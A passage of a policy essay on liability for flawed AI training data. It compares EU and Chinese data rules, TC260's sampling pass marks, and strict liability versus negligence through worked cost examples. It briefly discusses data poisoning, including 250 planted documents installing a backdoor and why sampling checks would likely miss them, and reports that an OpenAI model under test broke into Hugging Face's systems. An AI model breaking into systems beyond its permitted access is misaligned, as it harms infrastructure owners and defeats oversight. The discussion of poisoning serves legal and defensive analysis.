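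Kretschmer and colleagues would replace most of the advance requirements with liability for harmful outcomes. They argue that firms will look after their data if they expect to pay for harm, but will look for ways around a list of rules. They divide the liability between the developer and the deployer (the business that puts the system to use) by asking two questions.

Liability depends on how the data went wrong and on whether the developer delivers the system once or the system keeps receiving new data. The developer is liable for unintended problems, such as data made wrong by a change in the facts, with both kinds of system. If someone manipulates the data to influence the system, the deployer is liable when the system was delivered once, and the developer and deployer are both liable when it keeps receiving new data.

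Their example of a system delivered once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If a country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. This seems sensible for a fake plate, which the operator's staff might notice.

It works less well for poisoned training data. A clinic that bought a finished system would be liable for material a saboteur planted before the clinic had heard of the product, even though, of the two, only the developer could have filtered it out. Liability for the false leaflet would also depend on who added the extra zero. If an honest typist did, the developer alone would pay, but if a saboteur did, the company running the chatbot would pay too. The text is the same either way, and the family's lawyers might never find out who wrote it.

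The proposal is also clearer about who pays than about whether liability requires fault. In discussing open-source models, Kretschmer and colleagues say that liability could be strict or fault-based, which leaves the choice to legislators. They do insist that a developer should escape liability only if it has disclosed enough about its inputs. They would also require developers and deployers of continuously updated systems to correct unlawful output quickly. Such a duty could stop the chatbot from giving the wrong dose to a second family, but it would come too late to protect the first.

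### China's draft and final measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The draft would have required providers to "be able to ensure" the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, according to DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Chinese verb, *baozheng*, is also the ordinary word for "guarantee". As with the EU's first draft, no developer of a large model could have met this requirement.

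Three months later the government issued the final measures, which took effect on 15 August. In AGORA's copy of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must "employ effective measures" to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. The drafters relaxed other parts in the same way.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
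|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of training data | Providers must "be able to ensure" it | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase it |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Forbidden output | Providers must prevent its repetition within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must stop it promptly, make corrections, for example by retraining, and report it |
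| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct | None, though regulators can suspend the service |

The final measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Under them, the state is to treat the technology in a "tolerant and cautious" way and encourage innovation, which suggests the drafters were worried about burdening the industry. Unlike the French note in the Council, the text does not explain the change to the data rule.

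The Chinese duty is looser than the European one. Under the AI Act, a developer has to get as close to error-free data as it can. The Chinese measures require an improvement but don't specify how large it must be or what level of accuracy the data must reach. A provider that cut the share of false statements in its data from 10% to 9% would have made the data more accurate, and could say that its measures were effective.

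The measures kept some outcome duties. Providers must use data from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property rights.

### From "effective measures" to a pass mark

The Chinese standards committee TC260 supplied the numbers in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Several of the companies that would have to follow the document helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud.

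The committee's document is not a law, but it tells providers to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they file with the regulator. The Interim Measures require providers of services that could influence public opinion to go through a security assessment and file their algorithms. The document therefore affects whether a chatbot reaches the market.

It lists 31 safety risks and classes 29 of them as "illegal and unhealthy information". Some, such as discrimination, would concern regulators anywhere. Others reflect Chinese censorship, so whether data counts as clean under this system depends partly on whether it is politically acceptable.

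Providers must test each source of data before they collect from it, and they cannot use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal and unhealthy information. They must then repeat the test on the data they collected. A website with a million pages could pass with 50,000 bad ones, but if it had slightly more, the whole site would be excluded, including its good pages. The result also depends on what counts as a single source. A bad forum might pass if a developer counted it as part of a large and otherwise respectable website.

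The document still requires a provider that passes this test to "thoroughly filter out" all illegal and unhealthy information, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks. That wording reads like an outcome duty, but the final assessment allows a small share of items to fail. Staff must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of all 31 risks. Software must also examine at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% of those items must pass.

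A 96% pass mark allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. In a collection of a billion documents, the same proportion would be 40 million. The sample is large enough to test reliably for common faults. A collection with 3% bad documents would almost always pass, and one with 5% would fail more than 99% of the time.

Whether a developer has to make any real effort to reach the pass mark depends on how much of the data was bad before filtering. In the earlier example of a billion documents, 0.1% were bad. A random sample of 4,000 would contain about four of them, so the developer could pass without running a filter. For a collection like that, only the separate instruction to filter requires the developer to do anything.

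Neither check offers much protection against poisoning. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, as in the earlier example, a sample of 4,000 has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing any of them. If the inspectors found and recognised one, it would count as one of the 160 failures they may accept, and the collection could still pass.

The software check has the opposite weakness, because it would almost certainly examine at least one poisoned document but might not recognise any. A random tenth of the collection would contain about 25 of them. Even if the software caught all 25, the collection could still pass, because the pass mark would allow 2 million failures among the 100 million documents examined, and a harmless failure counts the same as one that should stop the training run.

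The document is much stricter about annotation, the work of labelling examples or writing model answers for the later stages of training. Staff must check a sample from every batch. If they find inaccurate content, the annotators must redo the work, and if they find illegal or unhealthy content, the provider must discard the entire batch. For safety annotations, at least one reviewer must approve each item. The document therefore comes close to imposing a best-efforts duty for data copied from the web and an outcome duty for data that staff have read line by line.

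A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since formalized the committee's work. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the standard was published in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies do not have to follow unless another rule requires it. It gives more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless there is permission to use them.

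The 2025 national standard also moves the assessment procedures, which formed a chapter of requirements in the 2024 document, to an appendix of "reference methods". This could give providers more freedom to choose their own tests, but the standard's stated purpose is to support filing and evaluation, and a company seeking approval has good reason to use the methods the regulator expects.

A companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data focuses on record-keeping. According to Digital Policy Alert, it requires developers to attach source details to every data sample, including the web address for material from websites. These details would help investigators trace a bad document after an injury, which neither the 5% limit nor the 96% pass mark can do. The standard also calls for a regularly updated list of at least 10,000 keywords for finding risky content.

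### Whether the softer wording changed enforcement

There is no evidence that it did in either the EU or China, because neither guarantee ever took effect. No regulator enforced one, so there is no earlier enforcement to compare with what came later. In the EU, the softer duty has not started to apply either, and no authority can penalise a breach of Article 10 before December 2027.

The final Act halved the maximum fine for breaching the data rules in Article 10, to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, the same limit as for other high-risk requirements. The Commission's 2021 proposal had set it at €30 million or 6%, in the same category as the use of prohibited AI. In both versions, the limit for large companies is whichever amount is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €300 million for not making the required effort, whereas the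 proposal would have allowed up to €600 million for not achieving the required result.

China's draft measures capped fines at about $15,000, which would have mattered little to a large company. The serious threat was the power to suspend a service, and the final measures kept it. A provider that fails to take effective measures may therefore have nearly as much to lose as it would have had for breaking the guarantee in the draft, which the final version dropped.

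It is hard for outsiders to judge how firmly Chinese regulators apply the standards. CSET considers it "unclear how enforceable" the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Providers send their assessment reports to the regulator. Unless the regulator publishes them, outsiders can see that a chatbot reached the market, but not whether its training data passed comfortably, passed with 160 failures, or passed only after the provider drew a second sample.

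## The case for strict liability

Lawmakers in Brussels and Beijing dropped their requirements to guarantee accurate data, which no developer of a large model could have met. Supporters of strict liability agree that some harm will occur however hard a developer tries to prevent it. They conclude that the developer should pay for that harm because it chose to take the risk and keeps the profits.

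*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) puts this in economic terms. Training and releasing a powerful model puts other people at risk, and the developer doesn't bear that cost. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A tax works well for carbon emissions because the damage per ton is fairly clear, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil thinks AI is closer to the reverse, because it is hard to say in advance how much risk a training run adds, but an injured person can often identify the system responsible.

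Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to decide whether the company was careful enough, which is the hardest question in a negligence case. If the family of the child who received the tenfold dose had to prove negligence, experts would argue over whether the company needed a fourth filter, or whether its staff should have read 300,000 pages instead of 3,000. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, adds in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove carelessness when the relevant decisions are "locked inside" a few companies' labs.

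### What a strictly liable developer would spend

Suppose a flaw in a model's training data could cause $1 billion of harm, and the developer can choose among three levels of cleaning. Expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by $1 billion.

| Cleaning | Cost of cleaning | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2 million | 2% | $20 million | $22 million |
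| Enhanced | $8 million | 0.8% | $8 million | $16 million |
| Exhaustive | $30 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $35 million |

A developer that must pay for any harm will choose enhanced cleaning, based on the last column. Enhanced cleaning costs $6 million more than basic and averts an additional $12 million of expected harm. Exhaustive cleaning would cost another $22 million and avert only $3 million more. The developer also bears the remaining $8 million of expected harm, although in practice it will pay either nothing or $1 billion.

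Strict liability therefore produces the level of cleaning with the lowest total cost, which is not the cleanest data a developer could achieve. The court needs only one figure from the table, the size of the harm, and even that can be some way off. With these numbers, the developer will choose enhanced cleaning as long as it expects to pay between $500 million and about $7.3 billion, assuming it has the money.

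### Whether to build the model at all

A court could get the same developer to choose enhanced cleaning by ruling that anything less is negligent. The best-known argument for strict liability concerns what happens after the developer makes that choice. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using the example of drivers and pedestrians.

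Under negligence, a driver who takes due care isn't liable for accidents, but careful drivers still sometimes hit people, and more often the more they drive. Because someone else bears those losses, the driver has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip, and will go out "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so will drive carefully and also skip trips that aren't worth the risk. Shavell calls the amount of driving the activity level, as distinct from the level of care.

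In the data example, a developer that meets a negligence standard of enhanced cleaning spends $8 million and leaves other people with $8 million of expected harm. Suppose the model would earn the developer $12 million before either cost, and nobody else would benefit. Under negligence, the developer would make $4 million, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $4 million, so it drops the project. That is the better result, because the model's total expected cost of $16 million exceeds its $12 million benefit.

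Courts rarely ask whether a careful company would have built the model at all, though in principle they could. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a road accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Shavell explains that judges would have to know far too much to answer the second kind of question. By the same reasoning, a judge in an AI case would have to decide how many chatbots there should be and which of them should discuss medicine.

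The same reasoning applies to anything else the standard of care leaves out, such as research on safety technology, which is Shavell's example. Suppose research could produce a filter that costs no more to run than enhanced cleaning but cuts the chance of harm from 0.8% to 0.2%. A strictly liable developer would save $6 million on each model, so it would be willing to pay for the research. A developer that already meets the negligence standard would save nothing, and it might raise the standard it has to meet by proving that a better filter was possible. Filters for web-scale data are still quite poor, so the incentive to improve them may matter more for training data than the question of how many models to train.

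When the people at risk are customers, Shavell's case for strict liability depends on what they know. Diners who correctly judge the risk of food poisoning will weigh it along with the price of a meal, so a negligence rule works just as well. But few parents know how often a chatbot gets a medicine dose wrong. Under strict liability their ignorance matters less, because the company would compensate them for harm and include the expected payouts in the price of the service. Shavell makes an exception for harms that money cannot compensate for, such as a death.

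Strict liability has its own weakness, because people who expect compensation have less reason to limit their exposure to risk. The law can refuse to pay careless victims, such as a parent who ignored the dose printed on the bottle, but this doesn't discourage careful parents from asking a chatbot medical questions all day. Shavell proves that when the two sides are strangers, no liability rule based on the losses and each side's care gives both the right incentives. Strict liability is the better choice where restraining the people who create the risk matters more than restraining those exposed to it.

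His proof rests on the assumptions that running the courts costs nothing and that nobody minds risk for its own sake. He sets aside the question of who ought to bear the loss, so the model can show that making the developer pay would lead to fewer and better-chosen risks, but not that the developer deserves to pay.

### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Shavell thinks his argument helps explain why. Blasting is unusual and easy for the law to single out, while the people hit by the debris are doing ordinary things.

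The legal test comes from the Restatements, summaries of American case law that courts often follow. Section 520 of the second Restatement of Torts, which Sykes quotes in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (2007), tells courts to consider:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk;
- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
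- how common the activity is;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

Great danger alone does not justify strict liability. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a concurring judge wrote that courts may not impose strict liability on the basis of the first two factors alone. The third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

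Training a model on the web easily meets part of this test because reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, as the experiment with 250 poisoned documents suggests. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School made a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), published on 29 July after an OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. He argued that developers themselves describe their safeguards as imperfect, so some danger to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions they take, as with dynamite or nuclear waste. He would consider holding the company that hosts a model and the person using it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full sum from either.

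Porcaro conceded that the case for strict liability is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for injuries and property damage. Limited in this way, it could cover a training data failure that leads to a wrong dose and puts a child in hospital. It would leave a large share of data problems, such as unfair credit scores, a leaked medical history or a copied novel, to other law.

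Whether the activity is common depends on how it is defined. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, but very few companies train the largest models, just as many people drive through tunnels but few blast them. It may be better to drop this condition from the test, since an activity doesn't become safer for bystanders when more people take it up. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell defends requiring that an activity be dangerous but argues that requiring it to be uncommon is a logical error with perverse results.

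Foreseeability is a more serious difficulty. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite causes harm within known limits, whereas AI can behave in ways that surprise even its engineers. This objection isn't strong for some data failures. Anyone could predict that a chatbot trained on the web would sometimes give false medical advice, even though nobody could have named the leaflet in advance. A blaster can't predict which window the rock will hit either. The objection is stronger for a hidden backdoor that makes a model do something nobody had imagined.

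The social value of AI could also count against the claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. That seems the most likely outcome for now. Porcaro and Weil both look to legislatures as well as courts. Weil wants legislation whatever the courts decide, because developers can respond to a liability rule only if they know about it before they train their models.

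### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a draft bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would settle the argument about the test for abnormally dangerous activities by declaring that developing, training and releasing the most powerful models is such an activity. A developer could not defend itself by proving that it had followed industry practice or that the model had acted on its own.

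The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill counts deaths and injuries together over 12 months, even if they come from separate events. The child in hospital would have no claim under the bill, but if the chatbot had recommended the same dose to 500 families within a year and their children had all become seriously ill, each family would have a claim. A developer that harmed 499 people would face only the existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

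The proposed rule would cover companies that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. If several such companies contributed to the model, each would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. Victims of contaminated data therefore wouldn't have to find out whether the bad text entered during one company's pretraining or another's fine-tuning.

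Companies that only supply data sets are exempt, along with universities, cloud providers, end users and businesses that build products on someone else's model. A developer that bought a poisoned data set would therefore owe the full damages, and could recover money from the seller only through its contract or other law. This would give developers a strong reason to check the data they buy. The exemption works less well when the seller knows more about the data than any buyer could find out.

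Developers of open-weight models would be liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that any version of the model causes within five years of release. A developer could be liable even if it had filtered its data well. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could reverse one set of filters for less than $100, so it is difficult to argue that the reversal was unforeseeable.

OpenAI, by contrast, has backed an Illinois bill with similar thresholds. The bill would protect developers from liability if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

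### The split in the European Parliament

In Europe the argument has centred on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault and causation easier to prove. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. A study the Parliament published in July 2025 had recommended going further, with a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems* reports.

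The dispute resumed on 22 October 2026, when the Parliament debated the global governance of AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. The Socialists wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development, and said that when a phone charger explodes "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that her opponents were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

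The AI Act does not resolve the complaint about compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, says in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) that fines may punish a company without compensating its victims. The Commission's reply was mainly practical. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products, including software.

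The division crosses party lines. Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group, had earlier joined Benifei in asking the Commission to revive the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

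### Tracing the harm

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but still has to prove causation. The difficulty depends on which cause the victim must prove. Suppose a chatbot trained on an inaccurate leaflet gives a parent bad advice, and the family sues over the resulting harm. If liability attaches to harm caused by the model, the family needs the chatbot's answer and evidence that the parent acted on it. If liability attaches to harm caused by bad data, the family must also show that the leaflet produced the answer, which could require retraining the model without it. A strict liability rule should therefore apply to what the model does, even when the rule's purpose is to improve the data.

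Courts are used to drawing inferences from outcomes. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without looking at the underlying data. Courts could similarly infer that an AI model caused an injury.

A rule about the model also leaves the developer free to choose the cheapest remedy. It might clean its medical training text, test the finished chatbot on thousands of questions about doses, or have the chatbot refer parents to a pharmacist. Legislators who want fewer children in hospital probably should not object to this freedom, though it would disappoint any who want clean data for its own sake.

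### Who would stop developing models

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that AI will become a foundation for most other economic activity, and that American law gives providers of such technologies significant or near-total protection when others misuse them. This is a fair argument about a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, but it has little to do with the wrong dose, because asking an ordinary question, as the parent did, is not misuse.

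Weil answers the worry that strict liability would hinder innovation by arguing that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits, and that such projects should be discouraged. The cost of liability also depends on the danger a model poses, so a small company whose model few people use for anything hazardous would expect to pay little.

That answer is weaker for developers that give their models away. Suppose a free model is worth $50 million to the public, while enhanced cleaning and the remaining harm cost $16 million. Releasing it is worthwhile, but the developer earns nothing to cover the $16 million and may well keep it private. Weil would pay for such benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits, rather than give developers a hidden subsidy by letting them pass their risks on to strangers. This is right in principle, but a legislature would have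 to pass the subsidy as well as the liability.

The Future of Life Institute's threshold avoids much of the problem by exempting developers below 10²⁶ operations, but a small developer can train on the leaflet as easily as a large one. Developers could also move abroad. Weil points out that they would still be liable for injuries in countries with strict rules, but that courts there may struggle to collect from a company with no assets within reach.

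### Whether insurers will cover the risk

Insurance would let a developer turn a small chance of paying $1 billion into a predictable annual bill, but insurers seem increasingly unwilling to offer it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. A September paper by Allen (2026) is titled *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capacity.

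Strict liability can't have caused this retreat, because the United States has no general rule of strict liability for AI. Companies also need insurance against negligence claims. Insurers might even find strict liability easier to price, because they would have to predict only how much harm a model will do, and not what a jury will think of its filters.

Weil would make insurance compulsory, with the required coverage rising as models become more dangerous. A developer could not release its model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital. But insurers may refuse because they have too few past claims to set a price, and the requirement would then block safe models along with dangerous ones.

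Weil proposes extra damages after near misses to account for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so divided among the victims, it would give each another $20 million. The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. American courts would also have to relax their usual requirement of malice or recklessness for such damages.

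Such damages could suit poisoned data, where a backdoor that produces gibberish might as easily have produced something lethal. But they would remove much of the simplicity that makes strict liability attractive. Jurors would no longer have to judge a filter, but they would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but replies that regulators must make the same estimate earlier and with less information. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes neither compulsory insurance nor damages for near misses, although it covers only harms that the institute says no "insurer can absorb".

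## The case for negligence

Under strict liability, a developer that cleaned its data carefully pays for an accident just as a careless one does. Supporters of a negligence standard think developers should pay only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They also expect the standard to rise as methods improve, without a legislature rewriting it. Few developers in 2020 could have been expected to plan for data poisoning that takes only a few hundred documents, but developers today know about it, so a court can demand more of them.

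Negligence is already the default rule in American law. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone, including AI developers, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), would build on this default. It aims to "clarify and reinforce the common law", which judges develop case by case, and to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

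### What the injured family must prove

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is the easiest for the family of the child who received the tenfold dose to prove. A company owes care to everyone its activity foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they signed a contract, so it doesn't matter that the parent, not the child, typed the question. Damage is also clear, since the child was physically injured.

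To show breach and causation, the family must prove that the company's cleaning fell short of reasonable care and that reasonable cleaning would have prevented the injury. Strict liability requires neither proof. Under negligence, the family loses if the company carelessly skipped a fourth filter but the leaflet looked professional enough to have passed it.

American courts have begun to hear such claims about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her son's dependence on a roleplaying chatbot led him to kill himself. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, the court let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the developers knew the product's risks and released it anyway. The ruling allows her to argue the claim but does not establish how careful the developers had to be.

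### The Hand formula

Courts judge whether care was reasonable by looking at how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how much a further precaution would have cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

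B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is its probability. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Applied to the developer whose data could cause $1 billion of harm, the formula gives these results:

| Next level of cleaning | Extra cost (B) | Fall in the chance of harm (P) | Expected harm averted (P × L) | Negligent to omit it? |
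|---|---|---|---|---|
| From basic to enhanced | $6 million | 1.2 percentage points | $12 million | Yes |
| From enhanced to exhaustive | $22 million | 0.3 percentage points | $3 million | No |

The court has to consider each level of cleaning separately. A developer that did only basic cleaning would prefer to be compared with exhaustive cleaning, which costs $28 million more and prevents only $15 million of harm. The family's lawyers should ask about enhanced cleaning instead.

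Under this formula, the standard can also rise as cleaning gets cheaper. If better software brought the cost of exhaustive cleaning below $11 million, upgrading from enhanced cleaning would cost less than the $3 million of harm it would prevent, and failing to upgrade would become negligent. A university or a rival could publish the improved method, and every other developer would then have to consider using it.

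### When the developer cannot pay

At $1 billion of harm, negligence requires the same enhanced cleaning that a strictly liable developer would choose. But the two rules have different effects on a developer that could not pay the full damages, a problem Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under strict liability, a company that can lose at most $400 million treats a $1 billion accident as a $400 million one, and so takes too little care.

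Let A be the most the developer can lose, in millions of dollars, and suppose it is less than the harm. Under strict liability, the developer's expected costs are:

- basic cleaning: 2 + 0.02A
- enhanced cleaning: 8 + 0.008A

Under strict liability, enhanced cleaning is cheaper for the developer only if 0.012A is greater than 6, which means that A must exceed $500 million. Under negligence, basic cleaning still costs 2 + 0.02A, because a developer that does no more than this is liable, but enhanced cleaning costs just 8, because a careful developer owes nothing. The developer will therefore choose enhanced cleaning if 0.02A is greater than 6, which means that A must exceed only $300 million. The threshold is lower because enhanced cleaning removes the chance of having to pay under negligence but only reduces it under strict liability.

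This can leave victims better off under negligence, even though they receive no compensation. Under strict liability, the company with $400 million to lose chooses basic cleaning, so victims face a 2% chance of an accident that leaves $600 million of harm unpaid, an expected loss of $12 million. Under negligence, it chooses enhanced cleaning. Victims then bear all the harm from an accident, but the chance of one is only 0.8%, so their expected loss is $8 million. If the company had more than $500 million to lose, it would choose enhanced cleaning under either rule, and victims would do better under strict liability.

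Large companies face the same problem when the potential harm is larger. If the harm were $10 billion and the other figures stayed the same, exhaustive cleaning would be worth its cost. A developer under strict liability would choose it only if it had more than about $7.3 billion to lose, whereas $2.75 billion would be enough under negligence.

These figures assume that a careless developer pays for every accident. In the $1 billion example, 40% of the accidents that happen with basic cleaning would also have happened with enhanced cleaning. If courts could identify those accidents and excuse the developer, it would be liable for only 1.2 percentage points of risk, and the threshold under negligence would go back up to $500 million. But courts usually can't tell which accidents those are. Since enhanced cleaning would have prevented 60% of the accidents, a court that applied only a more-likely-than-not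 test would hold the careless developer liable every time. Better evidence about causation would reduce this advantage of negligence.

### Tugboats without radios

A developer accused of poor filtering will probably reply that its competitors do the same. American courts have had an answer to this defense since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, a storm sank two of the coal barges that the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing up the east coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither captain heard the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter.

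Hand, who wrote this opinion too, held the owners liable even though they could fairly say that most tugs had no receiver, since only one company had fitted them as a matter of policy. He reasoned that radios were cheap and fairly reliable, that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts, not the industry, decide what reasonable care requires.

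Industry custom still matters as evidence, more often against a defendant than for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as a strong sign of negligence. A developer that skips a check its competitors run will find the omission hard to explain. Running the same checks as everyone else helps, but a developer that does so could still be found negligent. If filters as cheap as the ones O'Brien and colleagues used for biological weapons also worked for false medical advice, failing to use them would be much like the tug owners' failure to carry radios.

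Breaking a statute can also be strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Suppose a law required developers to check medical text against official dosing tables and the company ignored it. The family could rely on that breach, though they would still have to prove that the check would have caught the leaflet. If the company had instead failed to publish a summary of the copyrighted works in its data, the breach would not help the family, because that rule protects authors.

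### What developers can now foresee

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm. Most courts require only that the developer could have foreseen the kind of accident, not the exact one. Nobody could have predicted this particular leaflet, but a developer could expect to find false medical advice on the web.

Poisoning is more complicated because a third party does it deliberately. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend among courts to excuse a defendant when a third party's misconduct was unforeseeable. They add that public warnings from experts and from the companies themselves make misuse easier to foresee. They are discussing people who misuse a finished model, but the same reasoning applies to saboteurs who plant text in training data. Anthropic helped run the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, so a leading developer could not plausibly claim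 that the danger was unknown. Companies that store personal data already face negligence claims for ignoring known vulnerabilities in their systems, and a training set open to contributions from strangers is beginning to look like a known vulnerability.

The argument is even stronger for illegal images. Researchers have found links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, so a developer that now copies billions of pictures without checking them could not call it unexpected if they included such images.

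However, some foreseeable dangers cannot be prevented at a reasonable cost. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. If no affordable filter would have caught the 250 documents, a developer was not negligent in missing them. A court could still ask whether the developer gave less weight to pages where anyone can post, or whether it tested the model before release. Foreseeability therefore helps victims of poisoning less than it seems to, at least until defences improve.

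Another problem, Van der Merwe and colleagues warn, is that a company may decline to investigate or document its risks for fear that the records will help someone sue it. A developer can't escape liability by ignoring what any competent developer would know. But it may be the only one able to measure the error rate of its own filter, and then not knowing that rate could help it defend a lawsuit. Legislatures could require developers to investigate, or change the rules on proof.

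### What American lawmakers have proposed

The main American proposals of autumn 2026 set quite different standards, although politicians describe most of them as matters of responsibility or liability. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a "duty of care" for developers. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the duty would apply only to the most advanced models and that the bill would override state AI laws. As of 14 September, the negotiators had not published a text.

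The standard resembles negligence but would be enforced differently. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, and could send in government auditors, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". One child's overdose would not count as a catastrophe, so the family would almost certainly have to rely on other law.

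The bill looked unlikely to pass. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election. President Trump had already suggested he would not sign new AI rules, because he thinks the government's existing powers are adequate.

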